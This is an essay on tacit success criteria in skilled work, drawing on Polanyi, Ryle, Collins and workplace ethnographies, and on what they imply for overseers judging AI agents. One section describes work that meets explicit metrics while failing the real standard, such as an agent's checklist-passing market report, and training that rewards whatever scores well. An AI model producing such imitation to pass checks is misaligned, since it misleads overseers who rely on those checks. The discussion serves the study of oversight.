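# Overseeing AI agents in work whose success criteria are tacit

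## What tacit success criteria are and why they make oversight hard

A tacit success criterion is a standard that practitioners of a trade apply with some consistency but cannot fully state. Many kinds of skilled work have such standards. They matter for AI because people now give skilled work to AI systems, and someone has to judge the results.

Marking university essays is an everyday example. Many teachers use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model scores a piece of work. An essay rubric might have lines for argument, evidence and style, and a formula that turns the line scores into a grade. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) reports that experienced teachers sometimes find an essay mediocre, in their judgment, even though it does well on each criterion. They also find some essays brilliant that do not excel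 on every line. Teachers commonly respond by adjusting the line scores until the total matches the grade they believe is right. Sometimes they can name the criterion that the rubric lacked. In other cases they can see the quality clearly but cannot say what it consists of.

Longer lists do not obviously solve this. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection that Sadler cites from his own earlier work had more than 50 and was still incomplete. He offers a stringent test of whether a list captures quality. The list is sufficient if someone tries and fails to find or construct either an outstanding work that does not excel on all the criteria or a work that is strong on all of them but not actually good.

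Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often the mismatch occurs. The rubric could also be right and the teacher's overall impression wrong. Sadler assumes that each essay has a "true" grade which both methods approximate, and he admits that this begs a question. Others share his doubts about lists. Bloxham, in *Mark My Words*, cites several other researchers who dispute that markers can make their tacit knowledge explicit, and adds that students may answer the same essay question in very different but equally effective ways.

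### Knowing more than one can tell

This sense of "tacit" comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with ordinary skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually can't explain how she does it, and she can keep cycling even if her theory of it is entirely wrong.

Polanyi's explanation rests on the difference between attending to a thing and relying on it. Someone who recognises a friend in a crowd attends to the friend's face but relies on the set of the eyes, the line of the mouth and many other features she has never listed. Polanyi called attending "focal" awareness and relying "subsidiary" awareness. The two interfere with each other. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, as Polanyi observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), because the finger movements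 had meaning only as parts of the music. This suggests why an expert's account of what she relies on is often thin. Asking her for a list moves her attention from the whole to the parts, which look different on their own.

Much professional judgment is recognition of this sort. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi held that this knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock after those syllables, but they could not identify the syllables when the experimenters questioned them.

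It is easy to read too much into this. Polanyi allowed that research can bring some tacit knowledge to light, and he supplied a formula for the cyclist himself. To correct a tilt of angle *α* at speed *v*, she must steer into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*. Nobody learns to ride by taking that to heart. The formula is useless, Polanyi argued, until the rider knows it tacitly, and he drew the general conclusion that all explicit knowledge depends on someone's tacit grasp of how to understand and apply it. (The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it unwritten.)

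### What a list of rules leaves out

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

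Four years later, in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle developed this into a regress argument against the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about how to do it. Considering propositions is also something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, has to pick the one relevant maxim from thousands. If picking well required him to consider another proposition about which maxim to pick, then considering that one well would require yet another, and he could never make a move. So some intelligent performance must happen without first consulting a rule. Ryle's example is the wit, who knows how to make good jokes and detect bad ones but can't give a recipe for either.

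The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews several versions of the regress, which philosophers still debate. Carl Ginet replied that a person leaving a room can use her knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without formulating that proposition to herself. If knowledge can guide action in this way, the regress never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson also objected to the regress, arguing that only intentional actions draw on know-how and that a person may contemplate a proposition without intending to. A more recent version drops the appeal to intention and depends only on whether someone uses her knowledge intelligently, for instance by applying the appropriate maxim.

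This dispute matters less for judging work than one might expect, because on either account a person can know all the criteria and be unable to use them. Philosophers who think know-how is a kind of factual knowledge must also explain the chess player who has memorised every maxim and plays badly. They often say that he knows the maxims, but not in the practical way that would let him act on them. Ryle thought the reasons for skilled success could always be stated in principle, but that stating them does little for someone who lacks the skill.

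Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same worry about rules as simple as adding 2. In his example, a teacher asks a pupil to continue the series "+2" past 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he did continue in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may take that explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein stated the paradox in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* quotes: "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

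Saul Kripke later gave the puzzle an arithmetical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes. Suppose someone has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. All of their past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle is what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. Kripke read Wittgenstein as conceding that no fact about the person settles this. Many commentators reject that reading, and Wittgenstein went on to write that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it and show their grasp in how they follow it from case to case.

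No statement of a rule settles how to apply it, and people who apply it the same way do so because they share a practice. Historians can use "well supported by evidence" as a line in a marking rubric because they have read, marked and argued over a lot of history together. An outsider can understand every word of that line and still give the mark to the wrong essay.

### Tacit skills and tacit standards

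A tacit skill and a tacit standard of success can each occur without the other, but discussions of tacit knowledge often fail to distinguish them.

Cycling is a tacit skill with an obvious standard. A rider cannot explain how she balances, but anyone can see whether she has fallen off. Polanyi describes a reverse case, in which the procedure is explicit but the standard is tacit. The British police of his day built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides, each showing a facial feature such as a pair of eyes or a chin. A clerk could put the chosen slides together from written instructions. But only the witness can judge whether the finished picture looks like the man, and the witness cannot say what that judgment rests on.

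Work is hard to check when the standard for judging it is tacit, because the checker needs trained judgment that can't be passed on in writing. A tacit skill causes a checker little trouble, since anyone can see that a cyclist stays up even if nobody can explain how.

This distinction also helps clarify what the economist David Autor called "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. Programmers had to specify a procedure completely before a computer could follow it, so tasks that people perform without being able to state the procedure looked hard to automate. Machine learning weakened that limit, because a system can learn from examples what nobody has written down as rules. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of past games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Playing Go well is a tacit skill, but the standard for success is explicit, because the rules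 determine who has won. A system can also learn to write essays from examples, but no comparable rule determines whether an essay is good. Developers can now automate such work without being able to state what makes it good, but whoever checks the work still has no rule to judge it by.

### What an overseer has to go on

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A company might ask one to study a market and write a report for its board. The overseer is the person or institution responsible for judging the agent's work and stepping in when it is bad. In this example, the overseer would read the report, perhaps check the record of the agent's searches and calculations, and then accept the work, send it back or take the job away from the agent. Developers also have to judge the agent's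 work during training, on a much larger scale. They need a score for each of a vast number of attempts, and they adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so training does not correct flaws that the score misses.

Scores for training and grading usually come from verifiers, rubrics or models trained on human verdicts. A verifier is a program that checks an output mechanically. A software test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, and a proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line. Verifiers suit work whose standard somebody has written out in full. Sadler excludes such work from his critique, noting that in some technological assignments quality just *is* how well the solution works, how efficiently it runs and how it copes with difficult cases.

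Rubrics can also cover qualities that no simple program measures, because a criterion can use a word like "coherent". A person or a language model can do the scoring. However, this scoring has all the problems that the essay markers face, and the result depends on who interprets the words.

To avoid writing the standard down at all, developers can collect human verdicts. People grade or compare many outputs, a model learns to predict what they would say, and the model then scores new outputs in their place. This has an obvious appeal where the standard is tacit. But nobody can simply read the standard off the trained model, and the pupil who wrote 1004 is a fair warning about it. A finite set of past verdicts is compatible with more than one way of going on. (Kripke's puzzle is about meaning, not machine learning, so this is only an analogy.)

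### Competent work and its imitation

An explicit metric is a written standard that someone outside the trade can apply, such as a test, a count or a scoring rule. It normally stands in for something else that people care about. Competent performance is work that meets the standard practitioners would apply, through an ability that would carry over to other cases. Metric-satisfying imitation is work that meets the explicit metrics but fails the standard they stand in for. This can happen without anyone intending it. A student who has learned what earns marks can produce such work in good faith, and a training process that rewards whatever scores well can also lead to it. The problem is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

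Suppose an agent writes a market report that has the required sections, cites a source for each figure and contains no arithmetic errors. The report could still estimate the size of the wrong market, or bury the one finding that should have stopped the project. An overseer with only a checklist of those requirements couldn't tell such a report from a competent one.

Even a practitioner may not be able to judge competence from one piece of work, because a good result can come about without it. Ryle describes a drunk chess player who happens to make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. A master could have made the same move. The spectators put it down to luck because most of the drunk's other moves break the rules or have no connection with the position, and because he could not explain why he made it. Similarly, a soldier's bull's-eye may be skill or luck, and observers can find out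 which by looking at his other shots, especially when the wind strengthens or the target moves. Ryle thought a modest assortment of such evidence was generally enough.

His confidence is reasonable for marksmen, because everyone on the range can see where each bullet went and every shot adds evidence. When the standards are tacit, an overseer from outside the trade can't see how good each piece of work is. If she asks the agent for five more market reports and all five pass the checklist, she may be no better able to say which of them a good analyst would have signed.

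## Why some standards stay unwritten

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which differ in what it would take to write them down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that a newcomer needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a living language, belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Riding a bicycle through a city takes somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to behave appropriately in traffic.

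In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins explained what it would take to make each kind explicit. Relational knowledge becomes explicit when somebody says it, which can happen a bit at a time. Somatic knowledge can also be made explicit in principle, but scientists would have to work out how the body does the task, or engineers would have to build a machine that does it. Nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", because that would take a scientific explanation of social life. Collins didn't rule out such an explanation, but he thought small steps from what we know now would not lead to it.

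The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone trying to learn them, so it is easy to mistake a detail that nobody has mentioned for one that can't be put into words.

### Correct diagrams and dead lasers

Collins (1974) came to the subject by tracing how the technique for building the TEA laser spread between laboratories, in *The TEA Set*. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this gas laser in 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half of that. Building one was not a big project, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

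None of the respondents had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Respondents also described two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

Scientists kept some of this knowledge secret. One said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But builders also failed when nobody was hiding anything. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes one such case. A wire, or lead, connected the laser's upper electrode to a capacitor about the size of a car battery. The lead had to be short because the laser needed a very fast pulse, and a long lead has more inductance, meaning that it resists sudden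 changes in current. An ordinary circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they sit. Builders who worked from a diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, and the laser did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the lead short whether or not they knew why that mattered. People in the field described the difference in terms of inductance only later.

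The builders' written information left out a condition that mattered, and builders could also be told to meet one that didn't. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

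Collins acknowledged that a new, experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge, and that somebody might still reinvent the laser without any contact. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his later book, argues that if builders copied the short leads without noticing their length, it is hard to see how anyone *knew* that the length mattered. I would rather call this a habit than knowledge, but that doesn't help an overseer much, because a practitioner can't report a condition she meets by habit, even if she answers every question honestly.

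In this case, at least, the standard for success was explicit even though the skill was tacit. Everyone could see whether the laser fired, so builders knew when they had failed.

### When to believe a measurement

A dispute over sapphire is closer to a case of a tacit standard. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for detecting gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

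To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing and uses a laser to track how the ringing decays. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. A poor run therefore doesn't look like a failure, because it still gives a plausible number.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group trying to match the Russian result. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high reading in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good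 as he had said. They still believed him because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week with him, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the Glasgow physicists learned was easy to state once they had noticed it. Checkhov used much shorter threads, and he saved time by making exploratory runs in a rougher vacuum. Other things were harder to explain. The thread needed grease, and a book by the Moscow physicists recommended pork fat, but there were no words for the right amount. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. The Glasgow physicists found that this worked better with some people's skin than with others', and they began to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their notebook.

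The group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. The group used to accept a value if a morning's runs kept producing it, but Checkhov would spend days changing small details before he believed a number. Agreement between repeated runs was an explicit metric, but a poor substitute for his standard of success.

Even so, part of that standard can be written down. Collins suggested that experimenters report how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a new sample takes now. He also concluded that the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, the kind a native speaker has of a language, played no part here, because both groups already shared the "language of science". Contact with Moscow was not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

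### Salutes and greetings

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished two types of action, which helps explain why the collective kind is harder. People can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by repeating the same movements. Collins and Thorne give the example of a salute. A polimorphic action, such as a greeting, has to change with the social context. Someone who greeted a judge, a toddler and a grieving friend in exactly the same way might seem to be joking, hostile or mad.

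A machine can copy a salute because the movements stay the same, but whom to salute, and when, varies with the situation. Work often mixes both kinds of task. An agent that writes market reports can format every citation identically, but how bluntly it should tell a board that its favourite project will fail depends on the board.

Collins similarly argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the collective judgment of how much the finished product can vary and still be acceptable. If he is right, a trade's standards may be hard to write down even after engineers have mechanised most of its skills. Some tacit standards are individual, though, such as when a witness judges a police likeness against a memory that nobody else has.

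### How physicists ignored a paper

The best example of a collective standard comes from a 2014 study that Collins and Thorne revisit. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the orthodox design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor at a university. One respondent called the paper "professionally done" and said that the author knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists nevertheless recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it. Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field and listed eight components of the judgment:

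1. Their training had directed their attention towards some things and away from others.
2. They picked up on tacit aspects of the style.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by the author.
6. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The journal and the paper had an "incestuous" pattern of authors and citations.
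8. It was a typical cranky paper against relativity, a cause that physicists considered long dead.

The first item is Collins's own, and the physicists supplied the rest.

Several of these take experience to judge, though they look like facts anyone could check. A physicist's ignorance of the journal is informative only because, unlike an outsider, she has spent years in places where she would have heard of it if it mattered. Collins and Thorne accept that someone could build an index of self-citation for the seventh item, but they doubt that anyone could say where to set the limit, and they point out that their own paper cites Collins a great deal.

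The physicists decided that the paper wasn't worth their time without showing that it was wrong. They knew that such decisions can be mistaken, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne say that a wild idea can get a hearing, especially if it comes from someone the community respects. They give the example of Joe Weber, whose claim that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than physicists had believed received serious attention.

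### Can a model learn this from text?

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn what to ignore through conversation in small, closed groups. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, had noted that the committees he watched making technical decisions did no experiments or calculations. Their members talked, and at most reported the results of such work. Language models learn mainly from written text, and there may be little or nothing written about an idea when it is new. The models also don't take part in the physicists' meetings. So, the argument goes, they lack the experience from which physicists learn to judge what to ignore.

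This argument is about how people learn, and it leaves open which verdicts a model can reach. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from text, since fringe journals and their ideas leave a faint mark on the written record. They answer that physicists would not want to replace their sense of relevance with statistics, because statistics would exclude radical new ideas from the start. But the physicists' own shortcuts also count against an unknown author with a good idea. Researchers could measure whether a model would miss more of these authors than physicists do, for example with models trained on publication records. Collins and Thorne don't report asking a model to judge the fringe paper. Their experiment with models used a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, a probability problem.

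The lack of access may not be permanent either. They treat email and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, so a laboratory that gave an AI agent access to its correspondence would supply part of what they say is missing. They can imagine a model joining a community of physicists and learning from their conversations, as Collins did over 45 years without doing any physics himself, gaining what he calls interactional expertise. They expect it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins lacks too. They also worry that a model fed unrestricted speech would have nothing like the boundaries scientific groups keep around their discussions.

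They also write that models have reached PhD level at searching the literature but "not at the original thought element of the task", a claim that has held up less well. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts the July 2026 announcement of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which someone had found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant of a map built from polynomials is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses it. Anyone can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. AI systems have also proved other open conjectures.

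Collins and Thorne allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. In their view, such work needs time and resources but not creativity. A conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades fits that description poorly. If the exception covers it, the claim about original thought loses most of its content.

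The mathematics does not refute their argument about the fringe paper, however. A reader can verify the counterexample without knowing who found it or what mathematicians think of them, but no calculation shows whether a physicist should spend a week on a strange paper. Chuma and colleagues make the related point that a proof checker verifies only the endpoint. They also report the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that solutions found with AI often lead to fewer talks, collaborations and newcomers than solutions normally do. Judging which results deserve that attention is much closer to what the gravitational-wave physicists were doing.

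### Objections to the idea of tacit knowledge

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson deny that know-how is a separate kind of knowledge that facts can't capture. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must also know this under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly a form that can guide her riding. So she always knows a fact, which she can express by demonstrating and saying "this is how to do it".

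Checkhov could have said the same while holding a greased thread. His statement would have been true but useless to a reader in another laboratory. So Stanley and Williamson may be right about what know-how is, but written criteria would still be just as hard to produce.

The social theorist Stephen Turner instead disputes the collective part of the theory. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social. Evidence that people learn by interacting does not, in his view, show that a group possesses something over and above its members. In *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012), Turner also rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is sentence-like content that people retrieve when they explain themselves. He argues that they compose an explanation for a particular audience, using their ability to understand that audience.

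The studies of lasers and sapphire fit Turner's view as well as Collins's, because they show skills passing between people in contact. Some physicists in the fringe-paper study reached the same verdict, but similar, separate habits could have led them to it. If a trade has one shared standard, an overseer can consult a single well-trained member. If it has only overlapping habits, the overseer needs to consult several, and where they disagree there may be no right answer about what the trade requires. Turner's account of explanation also suggests that an expert would write different criteria for a colleague and for an outsider.

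A third challenge is whether machines can have tacit knowledge at all. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge in this sense falls between storing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers alone may not show which rule, if either, it uses. To know a rule tacitly, the program must have an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

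Davies thought that neural networks did not meet his conditions. Budding argues that current language models can meet them, and cites an experiment in which researchers changed a model's internal association of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. This also changed answers that nobody had edited directly. For example, the model answered that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

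This sense of "tacit" differs from Collins's. The location of the Eiffel Tower is easy to write down, and the experiment doesn't show that a model shares the standards of any trade. But it suggests that when a model's past verdicts fit several rules, researchers may be able to investigate its standard by changing its internal structure and seeing which verdicts change.

### What each kind implies for an overseer

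An AI agent that lacks relational knowledge is like the laser builders who had only the diagram. An overseer can tell it what is missing, but someone has to notice the gap first. She will usually learn more by watching practitioners work, or by asking what they would tell a new colleague in person, than by asking them for their criteria. She should also expect to keep finding gaps, because, as Collins and Thorne point out, new techniques constantly bring in details that nobody has yet written down.

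Somatic knowledge rarely calls for a remedy, because she can usually check the result without having the skill, as with the cyclist.

To judge work by a trade's collective standards, an overseer needs the judgment of people who are active in the trade now. A written record of their verdicts shows how they judged particular cases at a particular time, and it will go out of date as the standards change. For example, physicists did not always regard an attack on relativity as a sign of a crank.

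An overseer often won't know why a standard is unwritten. When a practitioner says "you just know", the reason may be a trade secret, an unnoticed habit or collective knowledge, which depends on belonging to the trade. One way to find out is to write down everything practitioners can tell her, give the list to a capable outsider and see where the outsider's verdicts still differ from theirs. More questions will close some of the gaps. Those that remain after several rounds are the best candidates for collective knowledge, provided the practitioners agree with one another about those cases.

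## Which occupational judgments metrics miss, as seen in studies of work

Ethnographers study people by spending time among them. At a workplace, an ethnographer might follow the same group for months, watching them work, sitting in on meetings and asking about particular decisions soon after they are made. She can then compare what she saw with the manual and with what people say about their jobs.

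The comparison is useful because practitioners often leave out things they rely on, even when they are trying to help. Orr and Crowfoot (1992), in *Design by Anecdote*, give an example from a company that makes photocopiers. A group of managers and researchers was thinking of giving the repair technicians portable radios. Technicians developed and spread much of their expertise by talking to one another, so the group expected them to use the radios mainly for that. But the technicians immediately thought of using the radios as telephones, and only secondarily, if at all, of talking to each other. They liked that idea too once somebody suggested it. Someone who had only asked them what they needed might have bought them phones. (They had a good reason to want phones, since they usually had to borrow the customer's.)

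Watching practitioners work also reveals criteria they seldom state, because they usually correct a trainee who breaks one.

### Repairs and war stories

Julian Orr, the anthropologist on the radio project, had already spent years studying photocopier technicians. According to Books in Progress, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto hired him in 1979 to provide technical support for a new computer and printer, and by 1984 he was studying the people who repaired the company's machines. Orr saw technicians improvise continuously, often with poor information about the state of the machine, and solve their most baffling problems by discussing them. The company's official position, by contrast, was that a technician only had to know how to read and use hand tools, because the service documentation would direct everything else.

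Technicians told each other what Orr called "war stories" about difficult faults and how someone had tracked them down. A war story combines facts about a machine with the situation in which those facts mattered. Orr and Crowfoot point out that the situation gives listeners a reason to believe the facts and also limits where they should apply them. A technician can compare the machine in the story with the one in front of him, which gives him some help with the problem that Ryle's chess player could not solve.

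The company measured the work by calls taken, calls closed, the time they took and the parts used, and it used these figures in technicians' appraisals. The figures leave out much of what went on with the customer. Technicians usually phoned ahead to say when they could come, and Orr and Crowfoot suspect that this did more to make customers feel looked after than the actual arrival time. Some also phoned afterwards, particularly if they had not found the problem or were not sure of the fix. The count of closed calls doesn't show whether the technician expects the fault to return.

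The expertise was real, since a photocopier that jams on every page is plainly not fixed. But that also means the documentation mostly lacked a tacit skill with a fairly explicit standard, like the cyclist's. The other half of the job was restoring the customer's confidence, and the standard for that was harder to state.

### What counts as a change in slope

For *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) videotaped archaeologists at a field school, where students learn to excavate. He uses "professional vision" to mean the ways of seeing that members of a profession learn from one another and hold each other to.

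One of the students' tasks was to record the colour of soil with a Munsell chart, a set of standard colour patches that archaeologists use worldwide. The student takes some soil on a trowel, wets it and holds it under holes in the chart to compare it with the patches beside them. Although this procedure is extremely explicit, two students looking at the same soil may disagree, because the patches are glossy and soil isn't, and the colour often falls between two patches. The completed form normally shows only the category they chose, not their doubts about it.

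In a harder lesson, a professor, Ann, was mapping the soil layers in the side of a pit while a student, Sue, measured points for her. Ann could tell from the way Sue moved the tape measure that she had misunderstood, and corrected her before she read out any numbers. She then told Sue to measure "wherever there's a change in slope". Sue knew what the words meant but still didn't know where to put the tape. Ann finally came over and pointed to the places, explaining that she needed a measurement where the ground stopped being fairly flat. The ground in a pit is uneven everywhere, so Sue had to learn which changes in slope mattered for this map.

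Reading the finished map also takes training. The archaeologists had measured only the dots, and Ann had joined them by hand. Competent archaeologists know this and sometimes ignore the lines. An outsider could check that every dot was in the right place and still trust a line nobody had measured.

Goodwin's other example shows the danger of relying on a profession's way of seeing. In March 1991 a man filmed Los Angeles police officers using metal clubs to beat Rodney King, a Black motorist they had stopped for speeding. At the first trial of four officers, the prosecution presented the tape as evidence that needed no explanation, but the defence called police experts to explain it. The experts divided the beating into ten separate uses of force, each with its own escalation, de-escalation and "assessment period". Officers could escalate if the suspect was aggressive. One expert, Sergeant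 Duke, saw the beginnings of aggression in King's bent leg and the slight rise of his buttocks as he lay on the ground. When the prosecutor asked if it also concerned him that someone had stepped on the back of King's neck, Duke said no.

The first jury did not convict any of the officers. At a federal trial a year later, the prosecutors offered another interpretation of the same movements, arguing, for example, that King's leg had jerked because someone had just hit it with a club. That jury convicted two of the four officers. Goodwin regards the new interpretation as a key difference between the trials, though the charges and the jurors were also different.

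Duke's training had taught him to notice very small movements by a suspect, and apparently to regard what officers did to the suspect as unremarkable. Goodwin adds that the officers could call an expert on how police see a suspect, but King had no equivalent expert to call, because victims are not a profession. Practitioners' trained judgment is therefore not enough when the work affects people outside the profession, so an overseer also needs to hear from those people.

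### How a label loses the know-how behind a diagnosis

Radiologists often have no definitive answer to check their judgments against. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, tried out five AI tools for reading medical images. They spent 11 months there in 2019, observed 31 meetings about the tools and interviewed the managers assessing them, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

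The managers had chosen tools with high scores, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC summarises how well a tool separates two groups, such as malignant and benign growths, across all possible cut-offs. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A tool that judged whether a child's bones were developing normally had scored 0.989. Another, which looked for cancer in mammograms, had scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists. The hospital then tested all five tools on its own cases, and each fell short of expectations.

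When the managers tried to work out why, they began to question the labels, the supposedly correct answers that developers use to train and score a tool. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish the experts' "know-what", the explicit knowledge that a label records, from their "know-how", the practices they use to reach a verdict and decide how far to rely on it.

The bone-age tool is an example of how know-how gets lost. A radiologist estimates a child's bone age by finding the closest match to an X-ray of the child's hand among the reference images in an atlas. Radiologists differ in which atlas and method they use. The estimate is in years and months, and the radiologist may be unsure of it. To make the labels, the developers averaged the estimates of three paediatric radiologists, and the tool learned to predict that average from the X-ray. The average does not show which atlas each radiologist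 used, how sure they were or whether they agreed. A high score means only that the tool's estimates match those averages. If Urbanside's radiologists had learned a different method, as one manager suspected, the tool could match its labels closely and still look wrong to them.

Labels can also leave out information that experts normally use. Radiologists compare a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. But the radiologists in the study of the mammogram tool did not look at earlier images, because the researchers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the tool. A radiologist who is unsure can also order another scan or a biopsy, or ask a colleague. The tool's only labels were "malignant" and "benign", so there was no way to record that a case needed more investigation.

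Lost know-how doesn't explain everything that went wrong. One manager complained that the brain-tumour tool had marked half the scalp. Such an obvious mistake seems more likely to have come from a difference in image quality, because the developers had worked with much cleaner images than the hospital's. The two breast-cancer tools were also developed with better labels than Urbanside's own. The mammogram tool's developers used biopsy results, and the ultrasound tool's developers used biopsies or a diagnosis after a year of follow-up. In most cases, Urbanside tested both tools against one radiologist's reading, so when a tool's result differed from that reading, the tool may sometimes have been right.

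Three of the tools went forward anyway. One sorted chest X-rays so that radiologists would see urgent cases sooner. A false alarm did little harm, because a radiologist would still make the diagnosis. The managers also thought almost anything would improve on their existing way of measuring brain tumours. So a tool that lacks the experts' know-how may still be worth having for a job where that know-how matters less.

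Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, advise managers to check which labels a tool's reported performance is based on. This remains good advice, but the tools at Urbanside were image classifiers that processed one examination at a time. A current general-purpose model can also read earlier scans and the doctor's notes, which give it some of the information those tools lacked. It still can't supply verified labels for bone age, where further tests do little to settle which estimate is right.

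### Agreeing on what is excellent

Panels that award research fellowships have even less to check their judgments against, because they judge work that nobody has done yet. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of such panels in the humanities and social sciences for *How Professors Think* (2009). The panellists came from different disciplines but had to agree on which proposals were excellent.

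Nearly all panellists valued originality, but they meant different things by it. Humanists often looked for a new approach to a subject, while social scientists were more likely to look for a new method. Panellists tried to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline, and they often deferred to whoever knew the field best. This was easier in history, where scholars tended to agree about good work, than in literary studies, where they were less confident that their field still had a common standard.

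A rubric with a line for originality would hide most of this. Two panellists could both give a proposal four out of five but mean different things by originality, or one could give it a two because she applied the wrong discipline's idea of it. Their scores also depended on the other proposals under review.

Literary studies may have only the overlapping habits that Turner describes. If a panel still agrees about a literary proposal by the end of the day, deference, persuasion or tiredness may be part of the reason. Lamont studied how panels reach their decisions but did not test whether the projects they funded turned out better than the ones they rejected.

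### Why workers write false records or leave things out

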